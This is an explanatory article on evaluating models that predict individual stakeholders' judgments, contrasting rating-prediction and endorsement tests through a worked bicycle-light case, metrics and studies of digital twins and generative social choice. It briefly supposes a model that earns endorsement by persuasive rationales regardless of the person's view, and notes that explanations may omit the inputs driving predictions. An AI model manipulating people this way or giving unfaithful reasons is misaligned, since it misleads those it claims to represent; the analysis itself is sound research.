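# Two ways to check whether a model speaks for people: predicting their ratings and asking for their endorsement

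## What are the two tests, and how do they differ?

Researchers and AI developers use language models to estimate what particular people would say about cases they have never judged. The person whose judgment the model should represent is called the stakeholder. A typical case is a conversation in which an AI assistant did something debatable. The model gives a verdict on whether the stakeholder would find the assistant's behavior acceptable, usually with a rationale, which is the set of reasons shown with the verdict.

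Researchers commonly check such a verdict in two ways. In the prediction test, a researcher has the stakeholder judge the case on her own and compares her judgment with the model's prediction. In the endorsement test, the researcher shows her the verdict, usually with its rationale, and asks whether it represents her. The two tests can give opposite results for the same model, person and case.

A model is useful because there are too many cases for people to rate themselves. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user sent one request a day, a panel of 1,000 people who each rated 100 conversations would cover one in ten thousand of a single day's requests.

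People can state principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) draws on PRISM, a dataset in which people wrote in their own words which principles an AI should follow whatever its task. One of them asked for it to be "friendly and uplifting in conversation". A person or a model then has to apply the principles to individual cases. In *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open language model, the developers surveyed people about the eleven articles of a Swiss AI charter, then had another model, Qwen3-32B, score individual responses from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter.

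Most people will agree that an AI should "be helpful" or "respect autonomy". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a critique of treating human judgments as ground truth for AI, warns that such agreement may not reflect any considered view. If so, it may not predict what the same people say about a concrete case. Voting has a similar problem. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) point out that when a process can write new options that nobody foresaw, nobody has voted on them, so the process has to extrapolate from what people said about other things.

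### One case, worked through

In a survey about which rules an AI assistant should follow, Ilse, an invented stakeholder, wrote, "Be honest, but respect the user's choices."

A man who sells bicycle lights online learns that the battery lasts three hours, not the eight his listing promises. He asks an assistant to draft a message to his buyers that plays this down. The assistant writes that battery life "may vary with weather and use" and leaves out the three hours. How acceptable was that, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable)? The two halves of Ilse's seven-word principle conflict here, and its wording doesn't settle which one takes priority.

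Ilse reads only the conversation and gives it a 2, which is her independent rating, *r*. A model that has her principle and a dozen of her ratings of other cases, but not this rating, predicts a 5, which is *r̂* ("r-hat"). If ratings above the midpoint of 4 count as acceptable, the model's verdict is that Ilse would find the assistant's behaviour acceptable. Its rationale reads: "You want assistants to respect the user's choices. How he talks to his own customers is the seller's choice, and the message contains no false statement."

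The prediction test needs only the two numbers. The error is |*r* − *r̂*| = 3 points, half of the largest error the scale allows. Researchers usually summarize the errors over *n* cases with the mean absolute error, (1/*n*) Σ |*r* − *r̂*|. Fish and colleagues had 100 US residents rate five statements about abortion on a seven-level scale and had a model predict each rating from the person's written answers and other four ratings. The mean absolute error was 0.93 points. No predictor can reach zero error, because people do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. The simulated respondents in *Twin-2K-500* (2025) were right 72% of the time, which is about 88% of the accuracy that people's own repeated answers achieved.

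Two prediction errors of the same size can affect the verdict differently. Predicting 5 for a true rating of 3 turns an unacceptable case into an acceptable one, while predicting 7 for a true 5 is also off by two points but leaves the verdict unchanged. A study of verdicts should report how often the predictions change the verdict as well as how many points they are off by.

For the endorsement test, the researcher shows Ilse the conversation, the verdict and the rationale, and asks, "Does this represent your view?" The score *e* is 1 if she says yes and 0 if she says no, and the endorsement rate is the average of *e* over people and cases. Ilse recognises her own principle in the rationale, finds the argument fair, and says yes, even though the model missed her rating by three points.

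Ilse saw only the case when she gave *r*. When she gave *e*, she also saw a conclusion and an argument for it, so *e* depends on how well the argument is written. The same conclusion with a clumsier argument might have got a 0. The argument cannot affect *r*, provided she gives *r* before seeing it. The first test also counts as a success when the predicted rating matches *r*, while the second requires Ilse to say yes.

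If Ilse sees the model's verdict before she rates the case, her rating is no longer *r*, because the verdict may have influenced it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this influence in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, who tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. It scored GPT-4's suggested tags using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model suggests fewer wrong tags and misses fewer correct ones. The suggestions scored 0.47 against the majority tags of annotators who worked unaided, but the same suggestions scored 0.79 against the majority tags of annotators who had seen them.

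Those annotators were tagging other people's words, while Ilse is reporting her own view, which she may hold more firmly, so the effect may not be the same size for her. But it is large enough that researchers who collect ratings after showing the model's output should not call the result a prediction test. An easy remedy is to collect each person's answer first. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of 88 crowd workers, models that each imitate one person's survey answers. In the closing survey, they revealed the twin's answer to a question only after the worker had given their own.

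### The four possible results

The model can pass or fail each test, so a single case has four possible results. In the table, Ilse's independent rating is always 2, while the model's prediction, its rationale and her reaction vary.

| | Ilse accepts (*e* = 1) | Ilse rejects (*e* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted well** (*r* = 2, *r̂* = 2; verdict: unacceptable) | The rationale points out that buyers need the battery life to decide whether to return the light. That was her reason too. | The rationale: "You don't trust people who sell things, so assistants should not write for them." She thinks no such thing, and refuses to have it said for her. |
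| **Predicted badly** (*r* = 2, *r̂* = 5; verdict: acceptable) | The rationale quotes her own line about the user's choices and notes that the message contains no false statement. She finds it fair and says yes. | She reads the same rationale and says no. By "choices" she meant what users do with their own lives, not what they tell their customers. |

The top-left and bottom-right cells are easy to read, since the tests agree. The other two need more care.

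A well-predicted verdict can fail because the reasons are wrong, as in the table, or because she does not want the model to speak for her on the matter. Something close to this turned up when Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Curiosity was a more common reaction than distress. Still, most participants found at least one inference uncomfortable, and some of these were correct: the user wanted them hidden or thought the system had no business knowing. These were inferences about people's lives and traits, not verdicts in their name, but they show that being right about someone does not guarantee a welcome. The digital twins of Chan and colleagues point the same way. They missed by 1.22 points on average on a seven-point scale, which the researchers considered accurate,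 and only 5.7% of the workers fully trusted their twin, while 25% did not trust it at all. (Trust in a system is a broader matter than acceptance of one answer, so this is suggestive and no more.)

The bottom-left cell, where Ilse started, can be read in two ways. The rationale may have reminded her of something she cares about and had overlooked when she hastily gave a 2. Or it may have persuaded her only briefly, and by tomorrow she would be back at 2. The second reading is plausible because *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people got worse at spotting a model's wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing. Those questions had right answers, though, and Ilse's case has none apart from her own view. Telling the two readings apart takes measurements beyond *r*, *r̂* and *e*, such as a second independent rating some time later.

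### What often passes for endorsement

An endorsement test needs a verdict that the model attributes to a particular person and her explicit answer about whether that verdict represents her. Many of the numbers in published studies that look like endorsement rates lack one or the other.

One substitute is a rating of a statement presented with no rationale and no claim to speak for the reader. Fish and colleagues had a model distil the opinions of their 100 participants into five statements on abortion policy, then asked a fresh sample of 100 people how well each statement captured their viewpoint. After the ratings were in, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement, choosing the matching with the best overall fit. Of the 100 people, 84 had rated their matched statement at one of the top two levels. This is good evidence that five statements can cover a population's views. But the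 model had never seen anything these people wrote, and nobody told them that a statement was their view or explained why it would be. Their ratings are therefore independent judgments of the statements, much closer to *r* than to *e*.

Satisfaction with a process is even further removed. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide an AI safety budget in three ways. They could personally join a discussion with AI agents, send an AI delegate (a model that takes part on behalf of one absent person), or give their input to a single model that decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining in person, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single model. The researchers also asked whether the delegate had represented people's opinions accurately and whether it had said things they would not say. Their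 answers explained virtually none of the gap in satisfaction between joining in person and sending a delegate. So people can believe that a delegate represented them accurately and still be less satisfied than if they had spoken for themselves. People could also be satisfied with a process that misrepresented them. For example, Ilse might enjoy a quick, polite interview, rate the process 8 out of 10, and never learn that the model then defended the seller in her name.

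When a user doesn't respond, their endorsement should be treated as missing. If Ilse never opens the email about the bicycle lights, for example, her *e* is missing rather than 1. Habermolt is a public platform on which AI agents write opinions and rank proposals for absent users, who can correct anything said on their behalf. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) reports that of 91 users for whom an agent hosted on the platform had submitted an opinion, 8 had ever revised one. Counting the other 83 as satisfied would give an "endorsement rate" of 91%. But users are not present when their agents contribute and may be unaware of most of the discussions their agents join. The opinions also seem not to have been very personal, since in one discussion 36 of the 54 that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues treat the low revision rate as a weakness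 of the correction mechanism and not as evidence of accuracy, which seems right.

### Why the choice of test matters

A system can pass either test while failing the other, and it does not take much contrivance to build one that does.

A model trained only to predict Ilse's ratings might do so accurately by learning that she gives low ratings to almost anything involving sales. But it would have no access to her reasons, so when the developers asked for a rationale, it would produce a plausible one about distrusting sellers, and Ilse would reject it every time. This model may be adequate for a company that wants to know how many stakeholders would object to a certain kind of answer, but it is useless for one that plans to publish the rationales as the voice of the public.

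A model that knows nothing about Ilse could still win her endorsement by writing the best possible case for whatever verdict it has to defend. If the writing is good enough, she would accept either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The model's endorsement rate could then reach 100% and still contain no information about her. How close real systems come to this depends on how far persuasive reasons can move people, which is an empirical question.

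One could reply that her endorsement is still what counts in the end. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, come close to this position. They trained models to write critiques on behalf of participants in a debate, and argued that a good stand-in need not copy a person's every word, so long as the group reaches an outcome that is worth as much to her. They measured that worth with another model, which estimated each participant's agreement with the final statement. They acknowledged that this was a proxy, and that the fidelity of any representative is "most solidly grounded in human endorsement".

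That is hard to dispute as an account of who has the authority to say what represents Ilse, but it helps less with the problem that made the model necessary. Both tests use a sample of cases that stakeholders see, and the developers then rely on the model for the millions that they don't. A low prediction error carries over to the unseen cases to the extent that they resemble the sample. For acceptance to carry over, Ilse must also have said yes because the verdict fitted her view. If she said yes because of the rationale, her acceptance doesn't carry over to the other cases, where the model's verdict takes effect without her reading a rationale.

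## How well can a model predict the ratings people give on their own?

Suppose four stakeholders rate the bicycle-light conversation, each without seeing a verdict. Ilse gives it a 2, Jonas a 1, Karin a 5 and Luis a 4. One model, which has no information about them, predicts a 3 for everybody. Another predicts a different number for each person but is always two points too high.

| | Ilse | Jonas | Karin | Luis | Group average |
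|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Flat model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| High model | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Which model is better depends on the measure:

| Measure | Flat model | High model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.5 points | 2 points |
| Pairs of people in the right order | 50% | 100% |
| Correlation | undefined | 1 |
| Error in the group average | 0 points | 2 points |

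The mean absolute error favors the flat model. Researchers often convert this error to an accuracy by dividing it by the largest error the scale allows and subtracting the result from 1. This gives the flat model an accuracy of 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75, which seems high for a model that uses no information about the people whose ratings it predicts.

The second measure is how often the model predicts a higher rating for whichever of two people gave the higher rating. The four people form six pairs, and the high model orders all of them correctly. The flat model's predictions always tie, and a tie counts as half, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing would on average.

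Correlation also depends on how far apart the ratings are. It is the covariance of ratings and predictions divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. The high model adds two points to every rating, which changes neither the order nor the spacing, so its correlation is 1. The flat model's predictions have no spread, so its correlation is undefined (some researchers record it as 0).

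The flat model predicts the group average exactly but gets every member's rating wrong. A company that needs only the average could use it, but not to find out who would object. The high model is better for that purpose. A few real ratings would reveal its two-point bias, and subtracting that bias would leave no error.

It also matters whether a study compares different people's responses to one case, as here, or one person's responses to different cases. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had models imitate 1,052 US adults in five games played for real money. When the model was given only a person's demographic attributes, its choices correlated 0.56 on average with that person's choices across the five games. Across people within each game, the correlation was 0.04. People tend to hand over more money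 in some games than in others, so a model can score well on the within-person measure by predicting how people usually play each game, without predicting how one person differs from another. Ratings of AI behavior probably work the same way. Nearly everyone would rate a death threat below a clumsy apology, so a model can predict that Ilse will too without any information about her.

### How high could a score go?

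The noise ceiling is the highest score a predictor can be expected to reach, given that people answer inconsistently. Researchers usually estimate it by asking the same people the same questions again, perhaps two weeks later. If people give the same answer both times 80% of the time and the model matches them 68% of the time, the normalized score is 0.68/0.80 = 0.85.

A normalized accuracy of 0.85 doesn't show how often the model is right. A model would get the same score if it predicted only 34% of people's answers correctly and people repeated only 40% of their own. The score also doesn't show how well a crude guess would have done. In the survey part of their study, Park and colleagues report a normalized accuracy of 0.77 for simulations that knew only demographic attributes, so 0.85 is a modest gain.

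A model can match a person's ratings more often than the person repeats them, so the repeat rate isn't a strict upper limit on accuracy. Suppose Ilse chooses between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and on any given day she picks "unacceptable" with probability *p*. If her answers on different days are independent, she repeats herself with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For this to equal 0.80, *p* must be about 0.89. A model that always predicts "unacceptable" would then match her about 89% of the time. Measured against that limit, the 68% model scores 0.77 instead of 0.85.

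The repeat rate also depends on the time between the two answers. If the gap is long, people's opinions may change, which lowers the repeat rate and makes the model look better by comparison. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it if the gap is short.

Other studies compare the gap between model and human answers with how much people differ from one another. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 people and five open models rated stereotypes of 50 identity groups. The distance between human and model answers was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline computed from variation within the human answers. This kind of baseline suits claims about a group, because no single answer can fit everyone when people disagree.

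Dividing a model's accuracy by the rate at which people agree with each other does not suit claims about a particular person, such as Ilse. If two randomly chosen people agree on 60% of cases, a model that matches each individual 68% of the time gets a "normalized" score of 1.13 and looks better than human. Dividing this way counts disagreements between people as noise, but a model of individuals should capture them. The model's accuracy for an individual should instead be compared with how often that person gives the same verdict when asked again.

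### What studies of individuals have found

Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview each participant for two hours about their life, work, health and politics. A model then read the transcript and answered survey questions as that person. Participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later. According to the summary in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), the simulations predicted participants' first answers 85% as accurately as their own second answers did on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

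In November 2026 Park and colleagues published new results for the same people, using Claude Opus 5.5. The model's predictions were 60.4% accurate when it had only demographic attributes, 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with the person's other survey answers, and 72.8% with both the interview and those answers. When participants answered the questions again, they matched their earlier answers with 79.5% accuracy. Using both sources therefore closed about 65% of the gap between the demographic predictions and participants' own consistency. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

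Randomly deleting 80% of the interview transcript lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. Replacing GPT-4o with the much newer Claude model raised interview-based accuracy from 65.6% to 69.4%. Giving the newer model more time to reason made no difference. A conventional classifier, trained on about 840 other participants' answers to each question, reached 72.6% without any interviews. The language model has the advantage of not needing other people's answers to the question it is predicting, which matters for conversations with an AI assistant because nobody has rated most of them.

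The model predicted people's choices in the games much less accurately. Within each game, the correlation across people between predicted and actual choices reached only 0.11, even when the model had both the interview and the survey answers, while participants' own two sets of choices correlated at 0.44. What people say about themselves apparently helps a model predict their other answers much more than it helps predict their choices when money is involved.

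In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of the digital twins from Twin-2K-500, which had done well on held-out survey questions. Each twin had one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The researchers gave the same people 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article.

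| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is about what the flat model achieved with Ilse and the others. Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts did not significantly improve accuracy, but it did help the model tell people apart. Peng and colleagues explain how both can be true with an example of two people of similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins based only on demographics might answer 3 and 3, while twins also based on the 500 answers might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

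Even substantial noise in the human answers would not fully explain a correlation as low as 0.20. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities of the human and twin answers. If people's answers had a reliability of only 0.5 and the twins were perfectly consistent, the corrected figure would be 0.20/√0.5, or 0.28, which is still weak. Peng and colleagues also tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none did better overall than GPT-4.1.

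The twins also stayed too close to the model's default answers, matching a twin given no information about the person more closely than they matched the person. Park and colleagues found the same for simulations built from demographics, but the reverse for those built from both interview and survey data, which matched the person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64% of the time. The tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the better result is that Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues predicted answers on new topics. Using Ilse's general principles to predict how she would rate a strange new conversation is more like what Peng and colleagues did, though adding a dozen of her ratings of similar conversations would bring the task closer to Park and colleagues' test.

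*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that situation. In the study, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of AI responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and answered "prefer A", "neutral" or "prefer B". A model then saw up to eight of one annotator's earlier judgments and predicted the next one. In the best setup, it beat a generic AI judge by 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. Examples from a different annotator helped far less, so the model was using information specific to the person.

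The personalized predictions did no better than always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer. On the 20 to 23% of items where an annotator departed from the group, the model got the exact answer about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among three options and, by definition, zero for predicting the group's answer. Those items are the main reason to model an individual annotator at all. These were older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current ones may do better.

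One practical response is to let the model predict only when it is confident. In Chan and colleagues' study of 88 crowd workers, the twin answered only when its confidence was above 75%. Those answers were off by 0.97 points on average, but the twin handed 48.9% of the questions back to the worker.

### Group averages are not automatically safe

Errors in predicting individuals can cancel out across a group. *Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found that the artificial voters often didn't match the human ones when ballots were complex. The outcomes were still fair and representative under voting rules designed to give each group of voters its proportional share.

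Errors cancel only if they point in different directions, and often they don't. Peng and colleagues' twins missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical question, roughly the error expected from polling ten people. They were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, as Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*.

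Hullman and colleagues describe two conditions that must hold before a researcher can simply use simulated answers in place of real ones. The test cases must not have been in the model's training data, or its score on them will overstate how well it does on new cases. The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to study.

The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose a developer asks whether older users object more than younger ones, and the model's predictions are half a point too high for older users and half a point too low for younger ones. If the groups are the same size, the average error is zero and each prediction is off by only half a point, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by a full point. That error could hide a real difference or produce a false one. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate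 still produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The remedy they favor is to keep collecting some human ratings and use them to correct the model:

corrected average = human average − λ × (model's average on the human-rated cases − model's average on the other cases)

The factor λ sets how much weight the model's ratings get. Suppose people's ratings of 200 randomly chosen conversations average 3.0, while the model's ratings average 3.6 on those 200 and 4.1 on 100,000 others. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 3.0 − (3.6 − 4.1) = 3.5. The model's average was 0.6 too high on the conversations people rated, so the researcher subtracts 0.6 from its average on the others.

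So far, adding predictions has only slightly reduced the number of human decisions needed. In one application, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. The correction also fixes only the average, so it gives a developer an unbiased estimate of what the public thinks of the assistant but doesn't correct the verdict about Ilse.

### The best predictor may have no reasons to give

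A model can learn to predict ratings from patterns that nobody has put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's accuracy depends on such patterns. They collected 317 million real-world judgments of 2.8 million texts, such as votes on short stories, acceptances of academic papers and prizes for proofs, and divided them into 42 prediction tasks.

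For each task, the researchers compared three kinds of model. The most restricted relied only on checks a computer program can perform, such as whether code passes its tests. The next could also use criteria stated in words and scored by a language model, such as "compares to appropriate baselines". The full model learned directly from the texts and the judgments, with the stated criteria as an extra input. The gain from adding the stated criteria to the programs is the articulable part of the preference. The further gain from the full model is the part the researchers could not put into words, which they connect, with some caution, to tacit knowledge.

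Each score is the share of pairs ordered correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. For votes on short stories, the full model scored 0.792 and the stated criteria scored 0.665, so the stated criteria achieved 57% of the full model's gain over guessing. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, they achieved at least 85%.

Adding more criteria did not close the gap between the stated criteria and the full model. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, but the researchers estimated that it would level off at 0.668 however many more they added. Better prompts and stronger judges did not close the gap either. When the full model and the stated criteria disagreed about which paper was likely to be cited most, the full model was right 4.4 times as often.

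An accurate prediction may have no reason behind it that anyone can state, which is a problem for a developer who needs both a verdict and a rationale. The developer can't rely on the model to supply the rationale, either. Hullman and colleagues review evidence that models' explanations can leave out the inputs that drove their predictions. The developer could instead restrict the model to stated principles, so that the rationale it gives is the one that produced the verdict, but this might make its predictions less accurate.

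It is uncertain how accurately a model can predict one person's ratings, because Spangher and colleagues studied preferences that groups share, and their method treats a single person's quirks as noise. The gap tended to grow with the number of people involved in a judgment, which suggests that one person's standards may be easier to state than a crowd's. Results from He and colleagues offer a little support. Their predictions improved when the model saw annotators' spoken reasons along with their choices, from 0.489 to 0.505 on harmlessness and from 0.501 to 0.537 on helpfulness.

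A more readable method isn't always less accurate. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full survey transcripts in Twin-2K-500 with a learned summary that shows which earlier answers count toward a prediction and in which direction. The share of exactly correct predictions rose from 0.573 to 0.623 in one wave of the survey and from 0.558 to 0.626 in the other. However, the survey answers that best predict a person's rating aren't the same as the person's reason for giving it.

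### What a high score leaves open

A model that reached the ceiling would show only that it can reproduce the ratings people gave. Ilse may have skimmed the conversation and missed that the seller knew the true battery life. If she skims it again two weeks later and gives the same rating, her mistake will look like a stable opinion in the retest, and a good predictor will learn to reproduce it.

The test can even penalize a model for being better informed than the person. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where their humans did not, and each correct answer that the human had missed lowered the twin's accuracy. This is the right way to score a model meant to forecast what people will say. A developer who wants to know what Ilse would think after reading carefully needs a different target, such as a rating she gives once she has the facts and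 some time.

She also has no part in the test beyond supplying her ratings. A company could take the ratings she gave in an old survey, train a model on some of them, check it against the rest and report a normalized score of 0.95. It could then use the model to issue verdicts in her name without her having seen one or agreed to the practice.

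## What did generative social choice find when it used both kinds of check?

Fish and colleagues checked both a model's predictions and its finished statements against people's ratings, but the people who rated the finished statements were new to the study. Unlike Ilse, nobody in the study read a view that a model had worked out for them in particular.

Their method, generative social choice, extends social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to questions with open-ended answers. Voters normally choose from a list. Here the candidates are all the statements anyone could write about a topic, and the goal is a short list, called a slate, that represents people in proportion to their views. The voting procedure relies on a language model for two kinds of answer:

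- A discriminative query returns the rating that one person would give one statement.
- A generative query returns a new statement for a group to agree on. Given a group and a number *r*, it returns the statement whose *r*-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

If *r* is the size of the group, the generative query looks for the statement that makes the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. If *r* is 1, it may return a statement that suits one person perfectly and nobody else. The researchers first proved what the procedure achieves when the model answers queries perfectly, then measured how well a real model answers them.

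### The guarantee

Suppose a slate of five statements has to represent 100 people, so that each statement stands for 20. The procedure works like this:

1. The model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. The statement joins the slate. The 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it become its group and drop out.
3. The same two steps follow for the remaining 80 people, then for 60, and so on until everyone has a statement.

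The resulting slate satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. If 20 or more people would all rate some statement at a certain level or higher, at least one of them must have a statement on the slate that she rates that highly. In symbols, with *n* people and *k* statements, there must be a way to match each person *i* to a statement ω(*i*), with about *n*/*k* people per statement, such that no group *S* of at least *n*/*k* people, statement α and level θ satisfy

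*u*ᵢ(α) ≥ θ and *u*ᵢ(ω(*i*)) < θ for everyone in *S*,

where *u*ᵢ(α) is the rating person *i* gives to α.

Suppose three statements must represent six people, so that each statement stands for two of them. Ilse, Jonas and two others think an assistant should not help sellers hide defects. Karin and a sixth person think that is the seller's business. A slate with one statement for Ilse's side and two for Karin's gives everyone a statement they like, which satisfies an older and weaker condition, justified representation. It fails the balanced version because Ilse's side has four members and its one statement can stand for only two of them. The other two are assigned a statement they reject, and both would prefer a second statement from their own side. A slate with two statements for Ilse's side and one for Karin's passes.

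To prove that the procedure works, suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at 5 or higher. All 20 are still present at the start of the first round in which any of them drops out, so their statement is available and its 20th-highest rating is at least 5. The model picks the statement with the best 20th-highest rating, so everyone who drops out in that round rates the chosen statement at least 5, including at least one of the original 20.

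Only one member of the group has to do this well, and the other 19 may do worse. Fish and colleagues show that it can be impossible to meet a stronger condition, that no 20 people all prefer the same other statement to their own. In their counterexample, three people with cyclic preferences must share one statement. Whichever statement they get, two of the three prefer the same alternative.

The procedure also needs a model that can consider many people's answers at once. With 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee the condition if the model considers only 16 people at a time, because each query might return a niche statement that only those 16 like and miss one that everybody likes. This worst case is unusual because it requires a separate niche statement for every possible set of people. If opinions have more structure than that, a random sample of people is enough for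 each query, and the sample needn't grow with the population.

All of this assumes that the predicted ratings are right. If the model wrongly predicts that Ilse would love the first statement, she drops out in the first round with a statement she dislikes, and no later statement takes her into account. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much such errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose every predicted rating is within β points of the true one and the model makes no other mistakes. A modified version of the procedure then guarantees the condition with a slack of 2β points. The error counts twice because the model can underrate a good statement, delaying its selection, and also overrate the statement people get instead. Boehmer and colleagues also proved that no procedure can guarantee a smaller slack.

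On a scale from 0 to 6, errors of up to one point can therefore leave a whole group with statements they rate two points below one they could have agreed on. If errors can reach three points, the allowed gap is six points, the entire scale, so any slate would pass. Because β is the largest error rather than the average, a model with a low average error can still have a β so large that the guarantee excludes no slate.

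In simulations with artificial opinions and random errors, slates came much closer to the ideal than in the theory's worst case. They still broke the exact condition fairly often. With small errors of every kind, even the most careful version of the procedure broke it in 45 of 100 simulated cases.

### How well the model predicted the participants' ratings

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues recruited a sample of 100 US residents that matched the country on gender and 2020 vote. Participants wrote answers to four questions about abortion and summed up their position in three sentences. They then rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") and explained each rating. GPT-4o predicted each rating from everything else the person had written and rated.

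The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average and put 86.7% of pairs of ratings in the right order. They ordered 83.3% of pairs correctly when two people rated the same statement, and 87.4% when one person rated two statements. So the model could predict who would like a given statement more, as well as which statements were popular. The procedure relies on this ability when it picks the 20 people to match with a statement. The simulations of Park and colleagues, by contrast, seemed to learn only which choices were popular in money games. Participants rated each statement only once, so the noise ceiling is unknown.

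This test was probably easier than predicting Ilse's rating of an unfamiliar conversation, because the model had read each person's opinion on exactly the topic in question. Some of the statements also drew very similar ratings. Ratings of the two pro-choice examples had a correlation of 0.88, so when one was held out, the model could almost copy its rating from the other. The example that would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards had no such close match, and the overall average doesn't show how well the model did on it.

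An earlier version of the study asked 100 US residents about chatbot personalization, which is closer to the question of how AI should behave. Each of its six statements gave a rule, a short justification and an example. The predictions were again typically within one level of the true rating on a five-level scale.

A more important limitation of the test is that the model wrote the example statements without seeing anyone's answers, whereas the statements on the final slate were chosen for their high predicted ratings. Choosing the highest predictions tends to select overestimates. If two drafts would both get a 4, but the model predicts 4.6 for one and 3.7 for the other, the procedure picks the first, whose predicted rating is 0.6 too high. Errors on the chosen statements may therefore be larger than 0.93 and more often overestimates.

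Real ratings of the chosen statements would have settled this, but the 100 participants never saw those statements. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they had to use predicted ratings. In one check, they drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and had the model write consensus statements for each. The model predicted that participants would rate a generated statement higher than one written by a random group member 74.5% of the time.

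### What 84 out of 100 measures

Three of the five statements on the final slate are pro-choice and nearly identical. One says abortion should be illegal in most cases, and one expresses discomfort with abortion but would permit it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life. As a baseline, the researchers gave GPT-4o all 100 participants' answers in a single prompt and asked for five statements. The 100 new raters saw all ten statements in random order, and the researchers matched raters to statements separately for each slate, with 20 raters per statement.

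| Rating of the matched statement | Slate from the procedure | Slate from one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 people | 28 people |
| Below "well" (3) | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The procedure's slate did better on every row, with 84 people in the top two levels against 78 for the baseline's slate. The difference is small, and the comparison uses only one slate from each method, so another run of either might have changed it. The score of 84 also isn't strong evidence that the procedure's predictions of individual ratings were right, because the baseline reached 78 with a single prompt that involved no voting procedure, no guarantee and no individual predictions.

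The matching is much of the reason both numbers are so high. Across all ten statements, the average rating was only 2.74. A person who rates five statements 6, 6, 5, 2 and 0 has an average of 3.8, but will probably be counted in the result as a 6. This is a fair way to test whether the slate has something for everyone, but it doesn't test whether a model can identify the right statement for each person.

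If the model had attributed Ilse's opinion to Karin and Karin's to Ilse, the mix of opinions in the group would have stayed the same, and so would the slate and its score.

The 84 is still good evidence that the slate covers the population's views. People rated statements from both sides of the argument, and they did not simply approve of whatever they read. The 20 people matched to the pro-life statement were very critical of the three pro-choice ones. With no separate rationale and no claim to speak for them, they were under little pressure to agree. (The statements themselves do contain reasons, such as the sanctity of life or a woman's control over her body. The survey told people that an ideal summary includes the reasoning behind their opinion, so a statement with the right policy and the wrong reasons could lose points.)

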